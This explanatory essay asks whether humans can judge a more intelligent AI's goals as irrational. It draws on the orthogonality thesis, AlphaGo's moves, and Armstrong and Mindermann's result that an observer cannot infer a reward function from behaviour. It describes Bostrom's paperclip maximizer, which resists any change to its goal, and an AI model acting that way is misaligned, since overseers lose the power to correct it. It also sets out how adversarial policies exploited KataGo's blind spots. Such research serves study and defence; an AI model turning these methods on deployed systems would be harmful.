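# Whether goals can be called irrational in agents more intelligent than humans

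## What it means to call a goal irrational

In everyday speech, an irrational goal is one that makes no sense to want. People have lately begun to apply the phrase to machines as well as to each other. Some writers on artificial intelligence (AI) expect that a machine much more intelligent than any human would never devote itself to something pointless. Others doubt that humans could tell whether its purpose was pointless. Philosophers have argued about irrational goals at least since David Hume in the eighteenth century, but they mostly had in mind humans judging each other, rather than humans judging a machine that reasons better than they do.

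In a hypothetical factory, the AI system in charge stops the production line for an hour every night, so the factory makes 40 fewer units than it could have. The engineers find no worn part, no order for the pause and no saving that would make up for the lost output. One of them calls the pause irrational. Here the AI is the agent, because its reasoning is being judged, and the engineer is the observer. The example also assumes that the agent reasons better than the observer, in a sense still to be defined.

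### Four complaints

The engineer could mean at least four things, and different facts would bear each of them out.

She may think that the AI believes something it should not. Perhaps it has concluded that the bearings will seize unless they cool for an hour, when in fact they would run until morning without trouble. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) gives a similar human example, in which a woman who wants a gin and tonic reaches for a bottle of petrol, thinking it is gin. Her plan fits what she wants and believes, but her belief is false. A false belief alone probably does not make anyone irrational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Rationality* (2023) recounts a case from the philosopher John Broome in which Lois does not know that the fish in front of her carries salmonella. She has a decisive reason not to eat it, but it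 seems wrong to call her irrational if she does. If a broken sensor has reported hot bearings every night, the AI is in Lois's position. The complaint is justified only if the AI had good evidence that the bearings were cool and ignored it.

An AI can also have sound beliefs and act badly on them. For example, it might want to make as many units as possible, know that pausing the line will lose 40 units, and know of no benefit that would offset the loss, but pause the line anyway. Hume's view doesn't allow us to call this a failure of reason. He held that reason discovers truth and falsehood, and that desires and intentions cannot be false because they don't represent anything. When someone chooses a useless means, he thought, the fault lies in the belief behind the choice. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites another of Broome's examples against this view. A man knows that his hotel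 is on fire and that the window is the only way out. He intends to live, but he sits on the windowsill singing until the flames reach him. Something has plainly gone wrong in him, even though he has no false beliefs.

A different fault is conflict among the AI's preferences. Say that it prefers a pause at night to a pause at noon, a pause at noon to no pause, and no pause to a pause at night. Any of these might be harmless by itself. Together they mean that whatever the AI does, it ranks something else higher. (Decision theorists have exact conditions for when preferences hang together.)

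Lastly, the engineer may object to what the AI wants. Suppose it wants the factory hall silent between two and three in the morning for its own sake. It knows how many units this will lose and accepts the loss. Its beliefs are accurate, and stopping the line is an effective way to quieten the hall. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a grimmer example, a madman whose strongest desire is to start a nuclear war and who knows which button will do it. When he decides to press the button, his beliefs, desires and intentions all fit together, so any fault in him lies in the desire.

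### Goals, and the standards for judging them

Only this last complaint is about a goal in its own right. The distinction between final and instrumental goals shows why. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is something it wants because it serves another goal. In the version just given, silence is a final goal. Cooling the bearings is an instrumental goal, because the AI wants cool bearings to keep the machines working. When the engineer calls cooling a foolish goal, she means that it doesn't help the machines or the output, so her complaint is about the AI's beliefs or its means. She can't make the same complaint about silence, because the AI doesn't want silence for the sake of anything else.

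Instrumental rationality is choosing means that serve one's goals well, given one's beliefs. In *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of someone who decides to give up smoking and who would be irrational to do nothing towards it. He also notes that taking the means to an end can be wicked or crazy, in which case one ought not to take them. This is a problem for the natural view that anyone who has an end ought to take the means to it. If an AI's goal were an hour of silence, and it could secure this only by locking the night watchman in a freezer, doing so would serve its goal, but nobody would conclude that it ought to.

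Instrumental rationality is one of several demands for coherence, which means consistency among an agent's preferences and choices, whatever they are about. Many philosophers now speak of "structural rationality" and extend the demand to beliefs. A standard example is a person who intends to shop for groceries today, believes that she must get on her bicycle now to do it, and does not intend to get on her bicycle. Each attitude may be fine alone, but the combination is incoherent. People who disagree about whether the shopping is worth doing can therefore still agree that she has gone wrong. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one can also judge coherence without knowing the person's situation or what information she has about it. The man on the windowsill is incoherent in this sense, and so is an AI that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A.

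Substantive rationality is a standard for judging what a goal aims at, as well as how it fits with other goals. Philosophers usually explain it as responding properly to reasons, a broad definition that also covers beliefs. Someone who stakes her life savings on a horse race need not be incoherent, but there are strong reasons against the bet. A judge needs information to apply this standard. For example, whether it is substantively rational for a person to aim at medical school depends on what she has learned about her chances, the costs and whether she would enjoy the work. Applying the standard to a final goal means asking whether there is any reason to want it at all. In the factory example, that means asking what reason there could be to want silence in an empty hall.

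The engineer's complaint about beliefs can fall under either standard. An AI that believed both that the bearings were hot and that they were cool would be incoherent. An AI that misjudged how strongly a year of readings counted against overheating might be consistent but still fail the substantive standard.

Not everyone agrees that substantive rationality deserves the name. Broome and some others, including the philosopher T. M. Scanlon in his earlier work, reserve "rationality" for coherence. They accept that an agent may have strong reasons not to do what it does, but they don't call this irrationality. Fogal and Worsnip disagree, and in *Which Reasons?* they defend a deep distinction between two sorts of rationality. The dispute is partly about a word, but it matters here because the engineer used that word. On the narrow usage, hardly any single final goal would be irrational, except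 perhaps one that contradicts itself. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an article in an online reference work on AI safety, gives the example of making the number of apples on a table even and odd at the same time. The AI's wish for silence at two in the morning does not contradict itself, so on this usage the AI is not irrational, however peculiar or regrettable its wish.

### Paperclips and the orthogonality thesis

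In writing about AI, the standard example of a goal that strikes people as senseless is the paperclip maximizer. In *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003), the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a superintelligence whose only goal is "something completely arbitrary", such as making as many paperclips as it can, and which resists any attempt to change that goal. *Paperclip maximizer (2022)* explains that paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a system, and because they stir little of the emotion that curing cancer or winning wars would.

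A paperclip maximizer's goal seems senseless to people because the machine wants paperclips as a final goal, rather than as a means to money or anything else. Arbital describes aliens who credibly offer a human a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. The human would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, and nobody would think her foolish for trying. The paperclip maximizer could make the same plans without being paid, so neither the paperclips themselves nor the planning can be what troubles people.

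Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, turned the example into a general claim, the orthogonality thesis, which holds that intelligence and final goals are "orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary". An agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could in principle have "more or less any final goal". The qualifier "more or less" allows for exceptions. A very simple system might lack the memory to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent mind with an urgent desire to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis is about which agents are possible, not how easily engineers could give a superintelligence a goal of their choice. Some people reject the thesis, and the essay *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* defends the view that, if there are objective facts about what is worth pursuing, a vastly smarter mind would see that pleasure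 is worth pursuing and paperclips are not.

The orthogonality thesis leaves open whether the engineer's complaint is right. Bostrom deliberately chose the word "intelligence" over "rationality", because some philosophers mean more by "rationality" than he wanted. By intelligence he means roughly instrumental rationality, which is skill at prediction, planning and matching means to ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. Bostrom says he need not take a stand on whether this man is irrational, because his point requires only that the man could be intelligent. Someone who accepts the thesis can therefore still call the paperclip goal irrational in the substantive sense. The thesis does rule out inferring that the factory's AI has a sensible final goal from the fact that it is intelligent,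 but it doesn't support the conclusion that the engineer has no business criticising a final goal.

### More intelligent at what?

The supposition that the agent reasons better than the observer also needs to be made more specific, because there is no agreed definition of intelligence. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, doubt that any single definition could be objectively correct, and *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) still compares candidates. "More intelligent" is used in at least three senses, and the engineer's standing to call the agent's goal irrational depends on which one is meant.

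The AI might be better than humans in only one domain. Bostrom gives the example of Deep Blue, a chess computer that was smart only at chess. Similarly, a factory AI could schedule production far better than any engineer. An engineer would be unwise to dispute its timetable on a hunch, but her opinion on whether silence is worth having would be as good as before.

It might instead be a superintelligence, which Bostrom defines in the same paper as a mind that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including general wisdom and social skills. He adds that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of reasoning, such a mind would do that better too. If there are right answers about which goals are worth having, the engineer has reason to doubt even her verdict on the silent hour. That doubt has limits, because Bostrom also warns that artificial minds may be prone to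 mistakes which "not even the most hapless human would make".

"More intelligent" may also mean better at reaching goals, whatever the goals are. Legg and Hutter define intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In *Universal Intelligence (2007)*, they count only performance across environments and reject adding a condition about limited resources. Bostrom's notion in his 2012 paper is close to this. Under this definition, the complaint about means is hard to sustain, since choosing means is what the AI is good at. The complaint about the final goal is unaffected, because the definition doesn't concern the quality of goals.

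Intelligence could be defined to include having good goals, so that a machine devoted to paperclips would not count as intelligent. Arbital answers that a redefinition would not change the machine's behaviour or power, which seems right. But an argument can fail if it shifts between senses of "intelligence". Müller and Cannon (2021) find this fault in the standard argument that AI threatens human survival, which they say relies on general intelligence in one premise and merely instrumental intelligence in the other. Häggström (2021) has defended the argument against them.

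### Meaning and detection

The engineer's remark raises two questions that people tend to confuse. The first is whether "irrational goal" has a definite meaning when the agent is more intelligent than the observer. The second is whether a human could apply the phrase correctly. The factory example shows how the answers can differ.

Calling an AI's goals irrational may have a clear meaning even if the engineer cannot reliably tell when it applies. Suppose she uses coherence as her standard, so that the AI's goals are irrational if its preferences run in a circle. She can apply this standard without knowing the AI's circumstances, but she has to know its preferences, and her log records only one stop per night. It doesn't show whether the AI would trade a stop at night for no stop at all, or a stop at noon for a stop at night. Substantive rationality would also require her to know what information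 the AI has, and even full disclosure might not be enough. Arbital's *Advanced agent properties* compares humans faced with a superior system's solution to someone in the eleventh century looking at the blueprint of a modern air conditioner.

Now suppose that the builders can open the AI up and read off its goals beyond doubt. It wants silence from two to three, for its own sake. Its preferences are consistent and its beliefs accurate, and the engineer knows this as well as they do. She calls the goal irrational because nothing speaks for silence in an empty hall. Her colleague, with the same facts in front of him, denies it because the AI's goals fit together. No further inspection of the machine will settle the matter between them. If nothing else settles it either, "irrational goal" has no definite meaning here, although humans can see everything about the AI that any proposed meaning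 would require them to check. (Strictly, nobody can apply a phrase correctly if it has no definite meaning. What the two of them can do without error is the detective work.)

Humans may never be able to tell whether a superintelligence's goal is senseless, but it would not follow that there is no fact about whether it is. The engineer with her log has an earlier problem, because she does not yet know what the AI wants, and the pause may serve a purpose she has not thought of.

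## Hidden reasons behind a stronger reasoner's odd acts

A colleague of the engineer could defend the AI's nightly one-hour pause without knowing its purpose. He might argue that the AI compares far more schedules than she could and foresees more of their consequences, so if the pause were simply a waste, the AI would probably have found that out before she did. She sees no reason for the pause, but she would also see none if the reason were beyond her understanding. He concludes that the AI probably has a good reason.

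People often reason this way about experts. A passenger who sees her plane turn away from the airport usually assumes that the pilot knows about traffic or weather that she doesn't. She would be less sure of this if he had just seemed confused, for example by announcing the wrong destination.

An agent can plan much better than an observer overall and still go wrong in places where the observer wouldn't. So the colleague can't conclude that the AI is probably right in this disagreement with the engineer just because it plans better. That also depends on how often the AI makes mistakes and how good the engineer is at spotting them.

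### What the pause could be for

Suppose the AI's goal is to make as many units as it can. It has worked out from years of vibration readings that running the line all night without a pause would carry a 1% chance each night of a breakdown that loses 6,000 units of production. The expected loss is 1% of 6,000, or 60 units a night. Assume that the pause reduces production by 40 units and removes the risk completely. The AI then gains an average of 20 units a night by pausing.

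The engineer has found no worn part, so she puts the chance of a breakdown at 0.1%. At that probability the expected loss is only 6 units, so the AI seems to be giving up 40 units to save 6. Her arithmetic is correct, but the pause is worthwhile if the chance of a breakdown is above 40 in 6,000, or about 0.67%. Her estimate is below that threshold and the AI's is above it.

She could switch off the pause and wait, but this would settle the matter slowly, because even if the AI is right, 99 nights out of 100 will pass without trouble. A run of 100 quiet nights has a 37% chance on the AI's figure and a 90% chance on hers, so it would favour hers by only about 2.5 to 1. After 300 quiet nights, the odds would favour hers by about 15 to 1. But if the AI is right, a 300-night trial would lose the factory about 6,000 units on average, even after counting the 40 units gained each night.

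The vibration readings are made up, and one could make up something similar to explain almost any act. If the AI stopped the line for three hours instead of one, a 3% chance of a breakdown would justify that too. So the possibility of a hidden reason is only weak evidence that the AI has one. The colleague needs grounds for thinking that this AI usually has one when it makes this sort of decision.

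### Efficiency relative to an observer

In the extreme case, the agent reasons so well that the observer should always bet that an odd act has a hidden reason. Arbital's *Epistemic and instrumental efficiency* calls an agent efficient, relative to an observer and within a domain, if it never makes a real error that the observer could systematically predict. An agent is epistemically efficient if the observer can't predict which way its estimates will be off, and instrumentally efficient if its strategy always achieves at least as much, by the agent's own preferences, as the best strategy the observer can think of.

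An efficient agent can still be wrong. Arbital's example is a superintelligence that doesn't know the exact number of hydrogen atoms in a star. A human shouldn't expect to know beforehand that it will overestimate the number by 10%, because the superintelligence could use any reasoning that led the human to this prediction to correct its estimate.

Arbital compares this to the prices of heavily traded shares. People who believe in efficient markets think that hardly anyone can reliably predict which way a price is about to move, though they accept that prices can be wrong and sometimes fall sharply. If an uncle boasts that he made a fortune by predicting General Motors's share price, they suspect luck. Arbital recommends being at least as suspicious of a human who claims to improve on an efficient agent's estimates. It admits that the comparison doesn't extend to plans, because markets put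 prices on things but don't choose between strategies, and nobody has yet used a stock market to design something like a nuclear power plant.

For plans, Arbital returns to the paperclip maximizer. Someone claims that it would follow plan X, but a human thinks of a plan Y that seems to yield more paperclips. If the maximizer is efficient relative to her, she should expect it not to follow X. She can't be confident that it will follow Y, though, because it may have found a better plan than both. If it does follow X, she should conclude that Y had a flaw she missed or that X will produce more paperclips than she expected, not that the maximizer blundered.

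In the factory, X is the pause and Y is running the line all night. If the AI is efficient relative to the engineer and its goal is output, she can conclude that running all night has a drawback she has overlooked, such as breakdowns, or that the pause has a benefit she hasn't counted, even if she doesn't know which.

For an efficient agent, the colleague's conclusion follows from the definition, but it is hard to show that an agent is efficient. Arbital says that nobody knows of an instrumentally efficient agent outside very limited domains such as noughts and crosses. Even in chess, where programs are far stronger than any human, Arbital doesn't immediately dismiss the idea that a human has found a better move. It advises ordinary players to treat a modern chess program as efficient relative to them, since it won't make any mistake that they could understand as a mistake. The same program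 can therefore be efficient relative to a beginner but not relative to a grandmaster with hours to think.

A powerful agent can still make errors that outsiders regularly predict. Large companies can do things that no single person could, but Arbital points out that a company's share price often jumps when it sacks its chief executive or drops a policy that outsiders had long known to be a mistake.

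One commenter on Arbital's article argued that a superintelligence would have to be efficient at everything. It would correct any bias it knew about, and by definition it would predict its own remaining errors better than humans could, so humans could never spot a bias it had missed. But the assumption about predicting errors is nearly the same as the conclusion. An agent could be better than humans overall at predicting its errors and still miss one that a human happens to see. Another commenter objected that few arguments about superintelligence need such a strong assumption, because people are usually talking about systems that are smarter than humans in only some ways. Someone replied, conceding that efficiency is often a stronger assumption than the conclusion requires, but arguing that enough cognitive power should be expected to produce it. The engineer's AI is probably smarter than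 humans in only some ways.

### How often a flagged act is a real mistake

For an agent that is good but not efficient, the engineer needs to know how much her own suspicion is worth. Three numbers determine this. Let m be the share of the agent's acts that really are mistakes, given its goal. Let h be the share of those mistakes that the observer flags as mistakes, and let f be the share of sound acts that she flags wrongly. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a flagged act is a real mistake is

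hm / (hm + f(1 − m)).

The numerator is the share of all acts that are mistakes she flags. The denominator is that share plus the share of all acts that are sound acts she wrongly flags.

Suppose the engineer catches half of all mistakes and wrongly flags 5% of sound acts. If the AI errs 1% of the time, it makes 10 mistakes in 1,000 decisions, and she flags 5 of them. She also flags about 50 of the 990 sound decisions, so only about 9% of her flags are correct. If the AI errs 20% of the time, she flags 100 of its 200 mistakes and 40 of its 800 sound decisions, so about 71% of her flags are correct. Her ability to spot mistakes is the same in both cases, but her flags are much more likely to be wrong when the AI rarely errs.

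A flag that is 9% likely to be correct may still be worth following up. If checking a decision takes her ten minutes and a bad one could lose 6,000 units, she should check it, even though the colleague's argument gives her a reason not to announce that the AI has blundered.

So far the engineer's abilities have stayed fixed while the AI improved, but in practice they would probably fall further behind the AI's. The further its reasons go beyond what she can follow, the more often its sound decisions will look odd to her, so f, the share of sound acts she wrongly flags, will rise. If f rises from 5% to 25%, her flags are correct only 2% of the time when the AI errs in 1% of its acts, and 33% when it errs in 20%.

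The formula is easier to read as odds. The odds that a flagged act is a mistake are m/(1 − m), the odds for any act of the agent's, multiplied by h/f. When h and f are equal, her flag doesn't change the odds, because she is as likely to object to a sound act as to a mistake. This is roughly what relative efficiency means here. She might know that the AI gets one decision in five wrong and still be unable to tell which ones. An agent can therefore be efficient relative to an observer because the observer can't tell its mistakes from its sound acts, and not only because the agent is good.

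The figure for m also has to come from situations like the one being judged. An AI might schedule ordinary nights almost perfectly but do badly during power cuts. If the engineer uses its average error rate to judge what it does in a power cut, she will trust it far too much. Board games are useful for seeing how much this matters, because everyone knows what a player is supposed to aim for and the result comes within hours.

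### AlphaGo's strange moves

In Go, two players take turns placing stones on a grid, each trying to surround territory and capture the other's stones by enclosing them. In March 2016, AlphaGo, a program built by Google's AI company DeepMind, won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, one of the best players in the world.

One example is AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game of its Go match. In *From games to biology and beyond*, Hassabis (2026), the head of DeepMind, recalls that professional commentators first thought the move was a mistake. According to *Stonefight at the Goke Corral*, the commentator Michael Redmond, a top-ranked professional, thought someone had transmitted the move wrongly. About a hundred moves later, Hassabis writes, the stone was in exactly the right position for AlphaGo to win the game. Google estimated the chance that a human would have played it at 1 in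 10,000.

That figure measures how surprising the move was, not its quality or superhuman insight. Google gave the same figure for the move by Lee, a human, that turned the fourth game. Winning a game doesn't prove that every move in it was good. Better evidence comes from moves that AlphaGo repeated and that professionals had time to study. *Innovations of AlphaGo* (Baker and Fan, 2017) describes several that broke with conventional theory but proved sound on closer inspection. One was an early invasion of the corner, which players had long thought unsuitable for the opening because it gave the opponent too much influence over the rest of the board. AlphaGo left out some of the exchanges in the textbook sequence, so it gained the territory and gave away much less influence. In another game it placed six stones along the second line from the edge, where, according to a Go saying, there is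 only defeat. Those stones kept White's groups apart, and AlphaGo slowly wore down White's influence and won.

This is DeepMind's account of its own program, but the behaviour of professional players supports it. At least one soon tried the corner invasion in an official game, and the Korean professional Kim Jiseok won a tournament game with another of AlphaGo's lines. People came to understand the reasons for these moves, much as chess grandmasters have since learned concepts that researchers extracted from a chess program.

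AlphaGo also puzzled people by playing slackly when it was ahead. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then the world's top-ranked player, by half a point, the smallest possible margin (DeepMind, *Number-One Go Player, Ke Jie, Tries New Moves in a Close Game*, 2017). Tom's Hardware's *'AlphaGo' AI Scores Narrow Win Against Ke Jie, World's Top 'Go' Player* reports Hassabis's explanation that AlphaGo does not particularly aim to win by a lot. It maximises its chance of winning. Given one move with a 90% chance of winning by ten points and another with a 95% chance of winning by half a point, it plays the second, although someone counting points would think it had thrown away nine and a half of them.

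Some of the slack moves have an even duller explanation. When a program is almost certain to win whatever it does, its estimated chance of winning hardly differs from one move to the next, so it has no reason to prefer the move that keeps more points. Such a move isn't clever, but it isn't a mistake either, given the program's goal. The observers who thought it was a mistake had misunderstood that goal.

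### When the odd move is just bad

During the Seoul match, Yudkowsky (2016), who writes about the dangers of advanced AI, applied the idea of efficiency to AlphaGo in *Eliezer Yudkowsky on AlphaGo's Wins*. He wrote the piece after the second game and posted it while AlphaGo was winning the third. Human professionals, he wrote, had thought AlphaGo was making mistakes. He argued that if an observer thinks one move is best and AlphaGo plays another, she should conclude that she misjudged one of the two moves, not that AlphaGo's move was inferior.

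AlphaGo then lost the fourth game. Hassabis (2016), in *AlphaGo’s ultimate challenge*, reported that AlphaGo followed Lee's brilliant 78th move with a mistake at move 79. Kierulf, in *Wishful Thinking*, picks out two later moves, 87 and 161, which were threats that Lee could easily answer and that lost points or spoiled later opportunities. He writes that AlphaGo's moves stopped making sense once its chance of winning dropped. This may come from the same feature as the slack moves. A program that chooses moves only by its chance of winning has little to guide it when nearly every move seems to lose or nearly every move seems to win.

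Yudkowsky added a note to his piece saying the fourth game had at least partly invalidated it. He now thought AlphaGo was probably "superhuman with bugs", meaning that most of its stupid-looking moves were too clever for humans to follow but a few were actually stupid. He also said its narrow leads might be a quirk of the algorithm rather than a sign of alien efficiency. He kept his original claim for chess, where he thought machines had been free of such flaws for years, a more confident view than the one on Arbital.

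People watching AlphaGo's match live could not always tell its good moves from its bad ones. In the fifth game, it played an early move that a commentator compared to its mistake in the fourth. In his report, Hassabis leaves open whether the move was an error or a creative new idea, and AlphaGo's win in that game doesn't settle the question.

Trusting in hidden reasons may have hurt Garry Kasparov, the world chess champion, in his 1997 match against IBM's Deep Blue. In the first game, the computer made a move that he couldn't explain. As Boyd relates, the author Nate Silver has argued that Kasparov took the move as a sign of superior intelligence and was badly shaken by it. The move seems to have come from a bug. According to The Conversation's *Twenty years on from Deep Blue vs Kasparov*, one of the designers has said that a glitch kept Deep Blue from choosing any of the moves it had analysed,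 so it picked one at random. Kasparov won that game but never beat Deep Blue again, and he supposedly played too cautiously for the rest of the match. Accounts of what he was thinking differ. If this one is right, the conclusion that the engineer's colleague recommends was mistaken in Kasparov's case, even though his opponent's play deserved respect.

### Blunders that an amateur can see

A defender of the argument could reply that AlphaGo in 2016 and Deep Blue in 1997 weren't yet good enough. Later Go programs are much stronger than any human, so perhaps their apparent blunders are all sound. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tested whether such a program still had serious weaknesses. They chose KataGo, the strongest Go program available to the public, partly because they expected it to be unusually hard to exploit.

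KataGo learned Go by playing against itself. Wang and colleagues trained another program, the adversary, which played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When the adversary planned ahead, it used KataGo's neural network to predict KataGo's replies, though it couldn't look inside the network. In the games it could only place stones or pass, like any other player. It started from random play, so it first faced early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win. The researchers also gradually let KataGo search further ahead. They measured this search in "visits", roughly the number of positions KataGo examines before each move.

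The first adversary won 99.9% of its games against KataGo when KataGo played without search. Training the adversary took 0.13% of the computing power used to train KataGo. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, when the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go, and then passing to end the game. Because these wins could be put down to a technicality of scoring, the researchers stopped KataGo from passing while it could still affect the result. The adversary then lost all of its next 1,000 games.

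The researchers then trained a new adversary against the repaired KataGo, which found a weakness in how KataGo played Go. The adversary led KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounded and captured it. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than the best humans with 4,096 visits a move, but the adversary beat it at that setting in 97.3% of 1,000 games. With 10 million visits, which would take more than an hour a move on good home hardware, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games.

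The adversary is a terrible Go player. Human amateurs beat it, so its wins over KataGo can't come from a deeper understanding of the game. The researchers say it provokes blunders that a human would avoid. One of the researchers, a strong player, learned the trick by studying the adversary's games. Without a computer's help, he then won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional could expect to beat anyone.

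KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and it often changed that estimate only one move before losing the ring. An observer who doubted her own judgement and checked it against KataGo's estimate would have dropped a correct objection.

So KataGo isn't efficient relative to an amateur in Go as a whole, even though it would crush her in an ordinary game. This also shows why the error rate has to fit the situation. Enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited these weaknesses before. In ordinary positions an amateur who thinks she has spotted an error is almost certainly mistaken. Around a ring she may well be right. If KataGo went wrong in half of those positions, and she caught 90% of the errors while wrongly flagging 5% of the sound moves, about 95% of her flags would be correct.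 (These numbers are only an illustration.)

KataGo's developers tried to fix the flaw by starting a small share of its practice games from ring positions. The retrained program learned to beat the original adversary, but after Wang and colleagues trained the adversary further, it won 47% of its games against the new version at 4,096 visits. In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested this defence on later versions of KataGo, along with two other defences, and new adversaries beat all three. One of the other defences put KataGo through nine rounds in which an adversary looked for a new attack and KataGo then learned to resist it. The other was a new Go program built on a vision transformer, a different design of neural network. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual design learns to judge whether stones are safe by looking at them locally,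 which would fail for large rings.

| Defence | How the new adversary won | Visits per move by the defended program | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Practice on ring positions (KataGo, December 2023) | Got KataGo to give away two stones needlessly | 512 | 91% |
| Same program | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| More practice, including on both attacks above (KataGo, May 2024) | Larger, oblong ring | 65,536 | 56% |
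| Nine rounds of attack and defence | Ring around a very small group | 65,536 | 42% |
| Same program | Long ring, with many stones left open to capture | 512 | 81% |
| Vision transformer | Ring around small groups on a crowded board | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences meant that successful attacks took more computation, and some attacks failed when the program searched further ahead. The adversary that won 81% of its games against the program from the nine rounds won only 4% when that program used 4,096 visits. Tseng and colleagues also found that defending against any fixed attack takes little computation, and they think a large enough collection of attacks might produce a fully robust program. The rings had to change surprisingly little to beat the defences. To humans the differences between them are subtle, and one is about as easy to defend against as another. A novice can learn to defend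 against them from a short explanation, but each program still lost to a new version after training on many examples.

Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play training is the cause. When a program plays only against copies of itself, training doesn't correct a mistake they share, because no copy exploits it. If this is right, an agent's blind spots lie where its training never tested it, and they can remain even as it becomes superhuman everywhere else.

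This doesn't mean the engineer should expect her AI to be full of such flaws. Finding KataGo's took a hard search with a program built for the purpose, and nobody is doing that to the factory's AI. Wang and colleagues also accept that Go programs may be unusually vulnerable. But the results disprove the general rule that when a much stronger agent seems to blunder, the observer must have missed something. The colleague will have to explain why the pause is more like move 37 than like KataGo's failure to save a ring of stones from capture.

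### What a hidden reason can't defend

Even when the colleague's argument works, it defends only the AI's choice of means. Arbital's definition of instrumental efficiency takes the agent's preferences as given and compares plans by how well they satisfy those preferences.

AlphaGo's games have the same limit. Professionals came to admire move 37 because it helped AlphaGo win, not because it showed that winning at Go is worthwhile. Its half-point victories stopped looking careless once people knew that AlphaGo's only goal was to win. But its skill at winning narrowly and safely doesn't show whether such a win is better than a bold, large one.

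In the factory, the colleague's defence of the AI succeeded because the pause turned out to protect output, which the engineer also wants. If the AI wants silence for its own sake, the colleague can still defend the hour it chose, since the AI has probably compared every hour of the night. But he can't answer the engineer's complaint that silence in an empty hall is pointless.

A goal that looks final may turn out to be instrumental, and an agent might even adopt an odd goal because of the effects of having it. In either case, the colleague can repeat his argument, since the goal is a means to something else. But eventually he will reach something the AI wants for its own sake. To defend that goal in the same way, he would have to assume that agents who are better at getting what they want also want better things, and the record of Go programs is no evidence for that.

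The engineer's log would contain the same nightly stop whether the AI was preventing breakdowns, wanted silence, or had made a mistake.

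## Telling a strange goal from a mistake

The engineer could change the conditions to try to find out why the AI stops the line. Suppose she fits bearings that cannot overheat, and the AI still stops the line every night. She might conclude that it was never protecting the bearings, but an AI that wanted output and hadn't noticed the new parts would also keep stopping the line. Then she plays recorded machine noise in the hall from two to three, so that stopping the line no longer brings silence. The AI stops it again. Perhaps it never wanted silence, or perhaps it does and has misjudged what stopping will achieve. She can't rule out a goal without assuming something about how well the AI pursues its goals, or call the pause a mistake without assuming something about what it wants.

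### One policy, many goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) state this difficulty mathematically in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They considered machines that learn what humans want by watching them, a technique called inverse reinforcement learning, but the proof applies equally when a human watches a machine.

In their model, an agent moves through a series of states, taking an action in each. Its reward function, R, gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1, which measures how much the agent values it. Its planner, p, turns the reward function into a policy, π, which fixes what the agent does in every state, so p(R) = π. The planner contains all the agent's skill and all its faults, so a brilliant agent and a hopeless one could have the same reward function and behave quite differently. The observer sees only π and has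 to infer p and R from it, but different pairs of p and R can produce the same π, just as different pairs of numbers can multiply to 12.

Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every state, including states that never come up, so she would learn nothing new from the engineer's trials with bearings and noise. Their first theorem is that any reward function still fits the agent's policy. They prove it by defining a planner that produces this policy whatever reward function it receives. Any reward function, paired with that planner, therefore yields the policy.

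Researchers already knew that an agent's behaviour doesn't fully reveal its reward function. Doubling every number in the function doesn't change what the agent does, but this ambiguity is harmless because the agent still ranks its options in the same order. Two different goals may also call for the same action in one factory. If the agent always acts optimally, an observer could tell the goals apart by watching it in other factories, but without that assumption, no number of factories is enough.

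The planner in the proof belongs to one of three odd pairs that Armstrong and Mindermann construct, which they call degenerate. Each pair fits the nightly stop exactly:

| Planner | Reward for stopping at two | Reward for running at two | Why the AI stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 | 0 | It values stopping |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 | 0 | It hates stopping and always does what it hates |
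| Indifferent: follows a fixed timetable and ignores rewards | 0 | 0 | It would stop whatever it valued |

At other hours the AI runs the line, so the greedy pair assigns a reward of 1 to running instead, and the anti-greedy pair assigns −1. With the greedy planner, the AI never makes a mistake, because it wants exactly what it does. With the anti-greedy planner, everything it does is a mistake. The AI makes no mistakes with the indifferent planner either, because all the rewards are zero.

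A wrong guess about the AI's goal can lead to a much worse decision. Suppose the engineer must decide on the AI's behalf, once, whether to stop the line, and she wants to serve its real goal. Her regret is the difference in reward, measured by the AI's own reward function, between the best choice and hers. Stopping might be worth −1 and running 1, or the other way round. Whichever she picks, her regret could be 2, the worst possible. If she tosses a fair coin, her expected regret is 1 in either case, and no other method guarantees less. Armstrong and Mindermann use a theorem by Everitt and colleagues that extends this to long series of decisions. For any policy someone might follow without knowing the reward function, there is a reward function that makes the regret at least half of the worst possible.

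### Why the simplest account doesn't settle it

Hardly anyone would believe that the AI hates everything it does. The obvious reason to reject that account is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest account that fits. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the simplicity of a planner and reward function by their Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs them.

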